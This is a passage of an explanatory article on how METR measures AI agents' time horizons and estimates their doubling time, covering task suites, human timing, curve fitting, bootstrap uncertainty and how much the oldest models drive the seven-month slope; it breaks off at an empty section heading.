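# How fast AI agent time horizons are doubling, and whether the pace has accelerated

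## How a time horizon and its doubling time are calculated

An AI agent's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%, where length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. An agent here is a language model together with a program that lets it run commands on a computer, see the results and carry on for many steps. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) estimates that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, has a 50% time horizon of about four minutes. This means it succeeds about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person four minutes.

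METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI systems, introduced the time horizon measure in March 2025. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found that the horizons of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Estimates that cover only models from 2023 or 2024 onward are closer to four months, and in November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. To calculate a doubling time, METR first estimates a horizon for each model separately, then fits a line through the horizons of successive models.

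### Tasks and human times

The original suite had 170 tasks from three sets:

- Software Atomic Actions (SWAA) has 66 single-step tasks that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files is most likely to contain a password.
- HCAST has 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. The shortest take a minute (looking up a fact on Wikipedia) and the longest 30 hours.
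- RE-Bench has 7 open-ended problems in machine-learning research, each with a fixed length of eight hours. One is to make a training script run as fast as possible without changing its behavior.

METR wrote the SWAA tasks because older models fail almost all longer tasks. GPT-3 completed 65% of the SWAA tasks but none of the HCAST tasks. METR enlarged the suite in January 2026 and added harder tasks in November 2026, but the method below is largely the same for the published horizons from the first two versions of the suite.

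Kwa and colleagues measured how long the tasks take people using more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. Contractors with about five years' experience in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity did the longer tasks. They worked in the same computer environment as the agents and earned bonuses for success and speed. METR employees did the SWAA tasks on a web page that could accurately time work lasting only a few seconds.

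A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times people took on successful attempts. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), while the ordinary average is two and a half. Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because it predicts the models' success better and because completion times are roughly log-normally distributed (their logarithms follow a bell curve). In a January note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) estimates that ordinary averages would be about 25% higher. For 21 HCAST tasks without a usable human time, researchers estimated one.

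Dropping the failed attempts is more debatable. Of 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, 286 succeeded. Many failures had little to do with difficulty, since the pay scheme encouraged people to give up early and move on to a task they could finish. But if some people fail because a task is long and hard, the successes alone make it look shorter than it is, and the models' horizons are underestimated. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that taking the failed attempts into account raises horizons by 28 to 47%.

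### From successes and failures to a horizon

In the original study, each agent attempted each task about eight times. Each run counts as either a success or a failure. For tasks with a graded score, METR sets a threshold that represents human performance. For RE-Bench, the threshold is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

METR then fits the following curve to each model's results:

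P(success) = σ( β × (log h − log t) ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the human time of the task, and h and β are two numbers that the fit determines for each model. The function σ, the sigmoid, is an S-shaped curve that converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and it equals exactly one half when x is 0. That happens when t equals h, so h is the 50% time horizon. The other number, β, sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. With natural logarithms, the same formula has a simpler reading:

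odds of success = (h / t)^β

When β is 1, doubling the length of a task halves the odds.

The fit picks the h and β under which the observed results are most probable. In the notation of METR (2026), a March note on modelling assumptions, this means maximizing the sum over tasks of

w × [ S × log p + (1 − S) × log(1 − p) ]

where S is the share of runs in which the model succeeded, p is the probability from the curve, and w is a weight. The weights are there because many tasks are close relatives. Making a 3-by-3 crossword and making a 5-by-5 crossword belong to one "family", and a model that can do one can often do the other. A task from a family of n tasks gets the weight 1/√n, so a family of 16 counts four times as much as a single unrelated task, not 16 times.

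For example, suppose model B succeeds in 80% of its runs on 15-minute tasks and 20% of its runs on four-hour tasks. Its odds of success are 4 to 1 on the short tasks and 1 to 4 on the long ones, so a 16-fold increase in length cuts the odds 16-fold, and β is 1. The odds are even at one hour, which is four times 15 minutes and a quarter of four hours, so model B's 50% time horizon is one hour. The curve passes through both data points exactly because it has two unknowns. When fitted to 170 tasks, it passes near most of them but misses some badly.

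The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate p:

p-horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

The 80% time horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), or 15 minutes for model B. Kwa and colleagues found that real models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, and that the two grew at nearly the same rate. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both horizons are calculated from the same two-parameter curve. METR pointed out in its January note that a model's 80% horizon can even fall when the model gets better at the long tasks it usually fails, because the fitted curve becomes flatter.

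The definition of a horizon does not depend on the sigmoid, which is an assumption about the shape of the data. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian define the 50% horizon more generally, as the human time at which a model has a 50% chance of completing a task from a given population. They fitted a more flexible curve to METR's enlarged suite of 228 tasks and found that tasks barely get harder for AI between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Outside that range, difficulty rises roughly in line with the logarithm of length. A model that goes from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one has therefore advanced much less than one that goes from 30 minutes to five hours, although both steps are tenfold. This matters when comparing the pace in different years, but it does not make the exponential growth an artifact of the method, because the first stage of the calculation does not use release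 dates.

### From horizons to a doubling time

Release dates come in at the second stage. METR takes the models that were among the most capable when they came out (frontier models), plots the logarithm of each one's horizon against its release date, and fits a straight line by ordinary least squares:

log(horizon) = a + b × release date

Least squares means choosing a and b so that the squared vertical distances between the points and the line add up to as little as possible. On a logarithmic scale equal steps upward are equal multiplications, so a straight line corresponds to a constant doubling time:

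doubling time = log 2 / b

If the logarithms are base 2, b is the number of doublings per month (or per day), and the doubling time is 1/b.

In the same example, model A came out six months before model B and has a horizon of 15 minutes, and model C came out six months after model B and has a horizon of two hours.

| Model | Release (months) | Horizon | Doublings above 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
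| A | 0 | 15 minutes | 0 |
| B | 6 | 1 hour | 2 |
| C | 12 | 2 hours | 3 |

The average release date is month 6, so the models lie −6, 0 and +6 months from it. The least-squares slope is the sum of these distances times the doublings, divided by the sum of the squared distances:

b = (−6 × 0 + 0 × 2 + 6 × 3) / (36 + 0 + 36) = 18 / 72 = 0.25 doublings per month

The doubling time is 1 / 0.25, or four months. Model B has no effect on the slope because it falls on the average date, and models at the ends of the date range can affect it most.

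A doubling time of T months converts to a yearly growth factor of 2^(12/T):

| Doubling time | Doublings per year | Growth per year | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.7 | about 3.3 times | 23 months |
| 4 months | 3 | 8 times | 13 months |
| 3.6 months | 3.3 | about 10 times | 12 months |

Short doubling times are easy to misread because small differences between them mean large differences in annual growth. Shortening the doubling time from 4 to 3.6 months, a change of only about 12 days, raises growth from eightfold to tenfold a year.

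Forecasts depend far more on the doubling time than on the current horizon. Kwa and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes. A horizon of one working month (167 hours) is about eight doublings above that, or 4.8 years at 218 days per doubling. If o1's true horizon were half as long, reaching one month would take one more doubling, or about 0.6 years. If the doubling time were twice as long, it would take another 4.8 years.

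### How uncertain the horizon and the slope are

METR estimates the uncertainty with a hierarchical bootstrap. A bootstrap treats the data as a stand-in for the population they came from, and resamples them to estimate how much the result would vary from one random sample to the next. METR resamples at three levels. It draws task families at random from the suite, with replacement, so some families appear more than once and others not at all. It then draws tasks within each chosen family, and runs within each chosen task, in the same way. Kwa and colleagues repeated the whole calculation on 10,000 such samples. The middle 95% of the resulting values is the 95% confidence interval.

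The resampling has several levels because runs on the same task are not independent evidence, and neither are tasks from the same family. Eight runs of one model on one task provide a good deal of information about that task but very little about others. Resampling only individual runs would therefore produce intervals that are much too narrow.

The intervals are proportionally wider for single models than for the doubling time. In the January announcement of its enlarged suite, METR (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 56 minutes on the original tasks, with an interval from 28 to 94 minutes, so the top is more than three times the bottom. Kwa and colleagues report a doubling time since 2019 of 207 days, with an interval from 166 to 240 days, so the top is about 1.4 times the bottom.

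The slope can be known more precisely than the points it runs through, for two reasons. First, the horizons range from seconds to hours, so an error of a factor of two in any one of them is small by comparison. Second, the errors are correlated across models. Tasks that take humans the same time vary a lot in how hard they are for AI, and a task that is unexpectedly hard for one model tends to be hard for the others too. Kwa and colleagues measured this by comparing each model's success on a task with the success its fitted curve predicts. The deviations had an average correlation of 0.38 between pairs of models, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one. So if a sample happens to contain easy tasks, all the horizons go up together, which changes the slope less than independent errors would.

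Suppose an easy set of tasks doubles the measured horizons of all three invented models, to 30 minutes, two hours and four hours. The line moves up by one doubling but its slope stays the same, so the doubling time is still four months. Now suppose instead that the errors are unrelated, and A is measured at half its true horizon and C at double. The horizons are then 7.5 minutes, one hour and four hours, and the doubling time drops to 2.4 months. If A is measured at double its true horizon and C at half, the horizons are 30 minutes, one hour and one hour, and the doubling time rises to 12 months.

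Real errors lie somewhere between these cases, because a correlation of 0.38 is well below 1. The correlation probably helps least when models are far apart in ability. For example, a sample of unusually easy eight-hour tasks raises a recent model's horizon but doesn't change GPT-2's, because GPT-2 fails them all. The bootstrap interval for the slope already accounts for this, because it is calculated from the same resampled tasks.

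The bootstrap treats the human times as exact, so it does not account for error in them. In its March note, METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. ErnestScribbler carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation it tried.

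This is again because an error common to all tasks shifts the line without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope, and there is less evidence about errors of this kind. Most of the longest tasks have only estimated times, and METR acknowledged in its January note that if those estimates are consistently too high or too low, the size of the apparent acceleration in 2025 could be wrong. ErnestScribbler identified another bias of this kind, that more skilled people may have attempted the harder tasks, but could not test for it without more data from METR.

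### What a horizon does not mean

The hour in a one-hour horizon is the time a human takes to do the task, not the time the agent spends on it. Agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes its measurements.

A model with a one-hour time horizon can have well above or below a 50% chance of success on a particular one-hour task. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the original tasks. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

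The time horizon also applies to a particular kind of work, mostly self-contained software tasks that a computer can grade. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen. The horizon also compares the agent with a person who is new to the project. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors real problems from METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, so an agent with a one-hour horizon may struggle with a job that an experienced employee finishes in ten minutes.

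## March 2025: a doubling every seven months since 2019

METR's first estimate of the doubling time came from models released in 2023 and 2024, and it depended heavily on which models the fit included. Kwa and colleagues tested nine frontier and near-frontier models on the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. Horizons doubled about every six months with Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) added, but about every three months with the 2024 models alone. Those rates imply fourfold and sixteenfold growth a year, so forecasts two years ahead would differ by a factor of 16.

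The data covered too short a range to choose between the two figures. They spanned two years and about five doublings, and only two of the models were from 2023, both versions of GPT-4. If the estimate of the last model's horizon were off by a factor of two, the error would be one doubling in five. Kwa and colleagues concluded that an extrapolation from these data would not be robust, so they turned to older models to get a longer range.

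### Scoring GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5

METR wrote the SWAA tasks so it could score these models. The tasks come in five families. In three, the model makes a multiple-choice decision about which file has a certain property, which team should investigate an alert, or what action a request calls for. In the other two, it fills in a missing word of code or solves a simple arithmetic problem.

To avoid favoring any model, the task writers drafted 71 tasks without running a model on them. They then dropped those that more than one human tester failed, which left 66.

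The early horizons are still rougher than the later ones, for several reasons:

- OpenAI no longer offers the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Kwa and colleagues tested the closest models still available, which OpenAI advertises as equivalent, and plotted them at the original release dates.
- GPT-2 can only take in a short text at a time, too short for METR's agent program. It received a score of zero on all HCAST and RE-Bench tasks without attempting them. This is a safe assumption, since the far more capable GPT-3 scored zero on the same tasks, and removing the assumed zeros made a negligible difference.
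- A model that guesses at random gets about a quarter of some multiple-choice tasks right, but the fitted curve assumes that guessing never works. Kwa and colleagues found no meaningful effect on their results. Any correction would lower the oldest models' horizons, which would make the trend steeper.

Most SWAA tasks take between 2 and 15 seconds and most HCAST tasks take more than four minutes, so a horizon of around one minute depends more on the shape of the curve than on tasks of that length. Success rates drop abruptly between the two sets, possibly because they were timed differently. SWAA timing started after people had read the general instructions, while HCAST times include reading them. METR staff watched 50 recordings of people at work and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how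 to submit an answer.

This overhead adds proportionally more time to a ten-minute task than to a two-hour one, and SWAA tasks have almost none of it. It probably makes the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 look somewhat too large and the progress after GPT-4 look somewhat too small.

### The 207-day estimate

With the older models included, Kwa and colleagues fitted a line through 12 frontier models released between 2019 and 2025. They found a doubling time of 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240 days), which means horizons grew about 3.4-fold a year (range 2.9 to 4.6). The first model, GPT-2, had a horizon of two seconds. The last, OpenAI's o3, had a horizon of 110 minutes, about 3,300 times longer, or 11.7 doublings.

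The doubling time in the first version of the paper, from March 2025, was 212 days. That version covered 11 frontier models, the latest of which was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR added o3 to its published measurements on April 16, 2025, and later versions of the paper include it. Since o3 lies above the earlier trend line and at the end of the date range, it makes the line steeper. METR also made small revisions to its other data. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon changed from 59 minutes in the first version to 56 minutes in METR's later list for the same suite.

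| | First version | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | 11 | 12 |
| Most recent model | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o3 |
| Its 50% time horizon | 59 minutes | 110 minutes |
| Doubling time, 50% horizon | 212 days (171–249) | 207 days (166–240) |
| Doubling time, 80% horizon | 213 days | 204 days |
| Doubling time, 2023–2025 models without SWAA | 191 days | 172 days |

The five-day change is small compared with the interval, and "about seven months" describes both versions. Kwa and colleagues published the paper at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, with "Software" added to its title.

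The 80% time horizon doubled every 204 days, almost the same rate as the 50% horizon, which doubled every 207. Over six years, that difference changes the ratio between a model's 50% and 80% horizons by only about a tenth. β in the fitted curve likewise had no clear trend. Newer models succeed on longer tasks, but their success rate falls with task length about as gradually as it did for older models.

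It is unclear whether the trend holds at higher success rates. Kwa and colleagues could not measure 95% horizons with confidence, because that takes a very large set of tasks with almost no scoring errors. METR expects a similar trend at those levels, but this is an extrapolation from the 50% and 80% results.

### Predicting the past from recent models

Kwa and colleagues also used the older models to test the earlier fit. They took the trend from 2023–2025 models on HCAST and RE-Bench, without SWAA tasks, and extended it back to 2019. If progress had been much slower or faster before 2023, the extended line would have missed the older models by a wide margin.

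In the current version, this fit has a doubling time of 172 days, compared with 207 days for the full period, so growth was about 20% faster. If the two lines meet in early 2023, then four years earlier the 172-day line is 8.5 doublings lower and the 207-day line is 7.1 lower. Their values for GPT-2 therefore differ by a factor of 2.7, which is small compared with the factor of 3,300 over which horizons range.

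METR considers the difference between 172 and 207 days to be within the margin of error. The 172-day estimate is based on few models, only two of them from 2023, so its uncertainty is large. It also lies inside the interval of the long-run estimate, though near the lower end.

The agreement between the two fits rules out a very different pace before 2023, but not a moderate acceleration. They also share their most recent models, so they are not independent. In the first version the gap was smaller, with doubling times of 191 days against 212, or 11% faster growth. The gap has probably widened because o3 moves a line fitted to two years of releases more than one fitted to six.

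### Why METR fitted an exponential

A constant doubling time means that horizons grow exponentially, and Kwa and colleagues compared this with two other simple curves. In linear growth, the horizon increases by the same number of minutes every year. In hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the horizon becomes infinite on a particular date. The simplest hyperbola is

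horizon = c / (T − t)

where t is the current date, T is the date on which the horizon becomes infinite, and c is a constant.

The exponential fits much better than either. METR fitted its curves to all the models, but the contrast is already clear if each curve has to pass exactly through GPT-2 (two seconds, early 2019) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (59 minutes, February 2025). The curves then imply the following horizons for November 2023, when OpenAI released a version of GPT-4 that METR had tested:

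| | Horizon in November 2023 |
|---|---|
| Linear | 46 minutes |
| Exponential | 12 minutes |
| Hyperbolic | 9 seconds |
| GPT-4, as measured | 9 minutes |

The hyperbola in this example also becomes infinite about one day after the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The exponential fit had an R² of at least 0.96, so the line accounts for at least 96% of the variation in the logarithm of horizon. This is strong evidence against linear growth, but weak evidence that the doubling time was constant. If 13 models were released at even intervals over six years, and their horizons doubled every eight months for the first four and a half years and every four months after that, a single straight line fitted to the logarithms would still have an R² of 0.98. When horizons grow a thousandfold, almost any steady increase looks nearly straight on a logarithmic scale.

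Detecting a change like this takes a curve with more parameters, and Kwa and colleagues decided against fitting one. They had 11 models at the time, and two parameters already described them well. With so few points, additional parameters would tend to fit the errors in individual models and make forecasts worse. They considered three kinds of curve:

- **Double exponential.** Here the logarithm of the horizon itself grows exponentially. An ordinary exponential is a special case of this curve, so it can never fit worse, and a slightly better fit would not show that the acceleration is real.
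- **Logistic.** This curve starts out like an exponential and later levels off. METR saw no sign of leveling off, and without one the data contain almost no information about where the ceiling is. As METR explains, small differences in the data would lead to wildly different ceilings.
- **Random growth models that can reach infinity.** These tend to produce very wide ranges of forecasts. Kwa and colleagues thought such ranges might be appropriate for the long term, but left this modeling out of the paper.

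There is also a theoretical argument for faster-than-exponential growth. In a comment on the LessWrong copy of METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo suggested that each doubling might take 10% less time than the previous one. Kokotajlo argued that an AI that could reliably do any task that takes a professional ten years would hardly need four more doublings to do tasks that take 160 years, and that at some point it would be able to do tasks of any length. The paper similarly argues that an AI that can do every task human experts can do, at a given success rate, has an infinite horizon at that rate, so the trend must eventually become faster than exponential if such an AI is ever built.

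Thomas Kwa, the paper's lead author, basically agreed with Kokotajlo but thought this kind of forecast was too speculative for an academic paper, because the data do not determine whether doublings get 10% or 20% shorter. If the next doubling takes seven months and each later one is 10% shorter than the one before, infinitely many doublings would take 7 / 0.1 = 70 months, or almost six years. If each is 20% shorter, they would take 7 / 0.2 = 35 months, or almost three years.

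Another commenter objected that METR's definition gives odd results for very long tasks, since it counts only successful attempts. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in about seven years, but that does not mean a skilled person could do it in that time. Kokotajlo came to accept that the conclusion depends on the definition. If a horizon measures only whether an AI can do tasks of a given length, not whether it does them as well as people, it could grow smoothly forever and pass the human level at some finite value.

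### What changes the slope and what changes only the level

Kwa and colleagues tested how much the trend depends on their data and choices by calculating when it would reach a horizon of one working month. They repeated the calculation with 10,000 random variations of each of these kinds:

- resampling the tasks
- resampling the runs
- resampling the models
- changing the settings of the curve fit, namely the weights for task families and the strength of regularization (a penalty that keeps the fitted curves from becoming too steep)
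- multiplying each task's human time by a random factor, drawn from the observed spread in how long people took

Most of the uncertainty came from the tasks and runs. In the first version, all the variations combined gave an 80% interval from late 2028 to early 2031. Under these variations, a doubling time much longer than eight months was unlikely.

Many errors, such as one common to all the human times, move the trend line up or down without changing its slope. METR's announcement of the result, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), gives the example of a tenfold measurement error, which would shift the forecast by about two years. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, which take 1.9 years at 207 days each. Random errors that differ from task to task partly cancel out, and the remainder also has little effect on the slope.

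The same reasoning applies to some further checks that Kwa and colleagues ran on a slightly earlier version of their analysis. They used only the fastest person's time on each task, then only the slowest. They also replaced release dates with estimated training dates, and removed RE-Bench. The results were largely the same. If the slowest person takes three times as long as the fastest on both short and long tasks, switching from the fastest time to the slowest raises the line without changing its slope. Using training dates shifts the line sideways, and would change its slope only if the delay between training and release had grown or shrunk over the years.

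The slope changes when an error affects short and long tasks differently. For example, giving partial credit instead of converting graded scores to success or failure raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon from about one hour to nearly two and made the trend steeper. Kwa and colleagues think both results are overestimates. On most tasks, averaging a score of 0.5 is easier than matching human performance half the time. This mostly benefits recent models because graded scores are more common among long tasks.

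The largest change came from using a different set of tasks, SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of real problems from large open-source projects such as Django. It includes estimates of how long each problem would take an engineer who has already spent a few hours getting to know the code. On this benchmark, horizons doubled about every 70 days, roughly twice as fast as on METR's own tasks for models from the same year.

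Most of this difference probably comes from the human time estimates. METR assigned 3.9 minutes to problems labeled as taking less than 15 minutes. Its contractors took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on the four they tried, a geometric mean of 33. On two problems labeled one to four hours, their times were close to the estimate. A person new to the project has to learn the code first, which lengthens a short task by a far larger proportion than a long one.

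The estimates therefore greatly understate the horizons of weaker models. Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, had a horizon of 50 seconds on SWE-bench Verified and 6.4 minutes on METR's tasks. OpenAI's o1, released later that year, had a horizon of 51 minutes on SWE-bench Verified and 39 minutes on METR's tasks. That is about a 60-fold increase on SWE-bench Verified, compared with a sixfold increase on METR's tasks.

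### What the interval leaves out

The interval of 166 to 240 days, or between 1.5 and 2.2 doublings a year, accounts for chance in which tasks METR included and how individual runs turned out. In its announcement, METR gave a much wider range, saying it was "fairly confident" in a rate of about 1 to 4 doublings a year, or one doubling every 3 to 12 months. The later estimates of about four months are inside this range but well outside the interval. This does not make the interval wrong, because it applies to the average pace from 2019 to 2025, and the pace can change.

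Kwa and colleagues attribute most of their uncertainty about the future to possible changes in the trend and differences between the test tasks and real work, which neither the interval nor the sensitivity analysis includes. They already suspected that growth had been faster since 2024. Fitting a line to only the 2024 and 2025 models moved the predicted date of a one-month horizon about two and a half years earlier.

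A computer scores all the tasks automatically, and none of them involve working with or against other agents. Few require careful use of a limited resource, and few can be ruined by a single mistake. To find out whether this affects the trend, Kwa and colleagues rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 such factors, which they called "messiness". Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, and their success fell by about 8% for each additional factor. But they improved at a similar rate on the messier and less messy halves of the suite. On tasks shorter than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points in both halves between 2023 and 2025.

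This is some evidence that the doubling time applies beyond very tidy tasks, but the suite's tasks are not very messy. The average task had 3.2 of the 16 messiness factors, and none had more than 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15.

METR estimates how long tasks take people using only successful attempts. This probably underestimates the longest tasks more than short ones, because people often succeeded on the longest tasks less than half the time. If so, recent models' horizons are underestimated more than those of older models, and the true doubling time since 2019 is shorter than 207 days.

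Finally, the interval treats the 12 models as fixed. Kwa and colleagues did resample the models in their sensitivity analysis, where the choice of models mattered less than the tasks and runs. But with only 12 points over six years, the slope still depends on a few releases at either end of that period.

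## The model releases that fix the seven-month slope

The 207-day doubling time comes from the slope of a line through 12 models. Nine of them came out after the start of 2023, and seven of those came out between May 2024 and April 2025. But the slope depends mostly on the three older models, because they came out so much earlier than the others.

### Leverage

Leverage is the power of one data point to move a fitted line. In a regression on release dates, it depends only on the dates, not on the horizons. The least-squares slope is a weighted sum of the logarithms of the horizons, and each model has the weight

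weight = (release date − average date) / (sum of squared distances from the average date)

If a model's measured horizon doubles, the slope changes by exactly this weight. The weight is zero for a model released on the average date and large and negative for one released years earlier, so a longer horizon for an old model flattens the line.

Statisticians usually express leverage as a number between 0 and 1:

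leverage = 1/n + (release date − average date)² / (sum of squared distances from the average date)

Here n is the number of models. If a model has a leverage of 0.5, making its horizon one doubling longer raises the fitted line at its release date by half a doubling. The leverages in a straight-line fit add up to 2, so the average among 12 models is 0.17.

The table below lists the 12 models. Six of the horizons (for the November 2023 version of GPT-4, GPT-4o, both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 and o3) come from the current paper by Kwa and colleagues. The other horizons and all the dates come from METR's original data, which the course page *AI Doubling Rate* reproduces. The last two columns are new calculations from these numbers, not results that METR published.

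| Model | Release date | 50% time horizon | Leverage | Doubling time without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Feb 14, 2019 | 2.4 seconds | 0.53 | 195 days |
| GPT-3 | May 28, 2020 | 8.9 seconds | 0.31 | 206 days |
| GPT-3.5 | Mar 15, 2022 | 36 seconds | 0.12 | 211 days |
| GPT-4 (March) | Mar 14, 2023 | 5.4 minutes | 0.09 | 207 days |
| GPT-4 (November) | Nov 6, 2023 | 8.6 minutes | 0.09 | 207 days |
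| GPT-4o | May 13, 2024 | 9.2 minutes | 0.10 | 205 days |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (old) | Jun 20, 2024 | 18 minutes | 0.10 | 207 days |
| o1-preview | Sep 12, 2024 | 22 minutes | 0.11 | 206 days |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | Oct 22, 2024 | 29 minutes | 0.12 | 207 days |
| o1 | Dec 5, 2024 | 39 minutes | 0.13 | 208 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Feb 24, 2025 | 56 minutes | 0.14 | 208 days |
| o3 | Apr 16, 2025 | 110 minutes | 0.15 | 213 days |

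The average release date is in mid-July 2023. With dates in days and horizons in doublings, the sum of the distances times the doublings is 27,998, and the sum of the squared distances is 5,793,245:

b = 27,998 / 5,793,245 = 0.00483 doublings per day

The doubling time is 1/b, or 207 days, the same as the published figure. METR's data list a shorter horizon for o3, about 1.6 hours, but using it lengthens the doubling time by only one day.

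GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 account for 72% of the sum of squared distances. The seven models from GPT-4o onward account for 28%, and the two versions of GPT-4 account for almost none of it.

### Refitting the line without some of the models

The seven-month doubling time does not depend on any single model. Leaving out any one of the 12 gives an estimate between 195 and 213 days, well inside METR's interval of 166 to 240 days.

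How much the slope changes when a model is removed depends on both the model's leverage and its distance from the fitted line. GPT-3 has the second-highest leverage, but removing it barely changes the doubling time because it is almost exactly on the line. Removing GPT-3.5 has a larger effect, even though it has less than half as much leverage, because its horizon is only half of what the line predicts for its release date.

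GPT-2 and o3 both lie above the line, at opposite ends, so they pull the slope in opposite directions. The line through the other 11 models passes through 1.2 seconds at GPT-2's release date, half its measured horizon, and removing GPT-2 makes the line steeper. The corresponding prediction for o3 is 47 minutes, less than half its measured horizon, so removing o3 makes the line flatter. (The result without o3, 213 days, is close to the 212 days in the first version of the paper, which did not yet include it.)

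Removing several models at once has much larger effects. These are also new calculations from the same table:

| Models in the fit | Number | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| All | 12 | 207 days |
| All except GPT-2 and GPT-3 | 10 | 172 days |
| 2023 onward | 9 | 185 days |
| 2023 onward, except GPT-4 (March) | 8 | 142 days |
| 2023 onward, except o3 | 8 | 212 days |
| GPT-2 to GPT-4 (March) only | 4 | 225 days |

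The last row uses only four widely spaced models out of the 12 and leaves out every model released in 2024 and 2025. Its doubling time is still within 20 days of the full result.

The nine models from 2023 onward give a much less stable slope. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 replaces GPT-2 as the isolated point at the start and accounts for half of the sum of squared distances. Without it, the doubling time falls from 185 to 142 days. Leaving out o3 instead raises the doubling time to 212 days, so in this data set the whole difference between the recent pace and the long-run pace depends on o3.

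A commenter on the LessWrong copy of METR's announcement suggested dropping the models from before 2022, arguing that AI assistance had been speeding up programmers for about two years and that the older models came from a slower period. The commenter guessed by eye that this would give a doubling time of five to six months, and the refit gives 172 days, or 5.7 months. Dropping GPT-3.5 as well raises the doubling time to 185 days. GPT-3.5 is the oldest model left in the commenter's version, and it makes the line steeper because it lies below the trend of the later models.

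Including the old models makes the slope more stable, but the the slope is a good guide to the current doubling time only if the pace was the same throughout. If the pace changed in 2023 or 2024, the line through all 12 models averages the two rates and describes neither period well.

### How good the oldest measurements are

Because the oldest models have so much leverage, errors in their horizons change the doubling time more than equal errors in newer models' horizons. If GPT-2's true horizon were twice the measured one, the doubling time would be 220 days, and if it were half, 196 days. The same errors in o3's horizon would give 202 and 212 days, and for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 they would change the doubling time by about one day.

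Removing GPT-2's assumed zeros on the longer tasks made almost no difference because the fitted curve predicts success rates close to zero on those tasks even without them. If GPT-2's success rate falls with task length about as fast as that of later models, a horizon of 2.4 seconds implies about a 6% chance of success on a one-minute task and less than 1% on a ten-minute task.

GPT-3 attempted these tasks and scored zero, partly because it could not operate the agent program. Kwa and colleagues describe runs in which it kept writing commands in the wrong format even after being reminded of the correct one. It is debatable whether this should count against the model, since using tools is part of what the tasks test. Either way, the horizon estimate would probably change little, because a model with a nine-second horizon would fail most HCAST tasks anyway.

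The substitute models are a larger source of doubt. For GPT-3, the fit uses davinci-002 in place of the original davinci, and for GPT-3.5 it uses gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct in place of code-davinci-002 and text-davinci-002. METR could not compare the replacements with the withdrawn originals on its tasks. If the replacements are better, the fit overstates what models could do in 2020 and 2022, and the line is too flat. For example, if the originals' horizons were half as long as their replacements', the doubling time would be 196 days.

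GPT-3.5 also has the least certain horizon of the three. It solved 95% of the SWAA tasks and 1% of the HCAST tasks, so its 36-second horizon falls in the gap between the two sets. This uncertainty has little effect on the slope, since even a two-minute horizon would change the doubling time only to 213 days.

An error shared by all three old models would distort the slope more than an error in one of them. One obvious source is that their horizons come almost entirely from SWAA tasks, while those of recent models come almost entirely from the other two sets. GPT-2 has measured scores only on SWAA, and the paper reports no SWAA scores for o3. The two ends of the line therefore have no measured tasks in common, and the slope depends on whether a second of SWAA time is equivalent to a second of HCAST time.

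The HCAST times include reading instructions and the SWAA times mostly do not, so the two may not be comparable. The doubling time would be 234 days if the three old models' horizons were twice as long on the HCAST scale, and 185 days if they were half as long.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found that dropping the SWAA tasks changes horizons on the enlarged suite by less than 10%, but the analysis included no models older than GPT-4.

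According to the same note, METR's curve fit mistakenly penalized steep curves until March 2026. The penalty tends to shorten the 50% horizons of weak models, so GPT-2's horizon may be somewhat too low and the trend line slightly too steep. The effect is probably small, since every 10% added to GPT-2's horizon lengthens the doubling time by less than two days.

### Release dates and unequal testing effort

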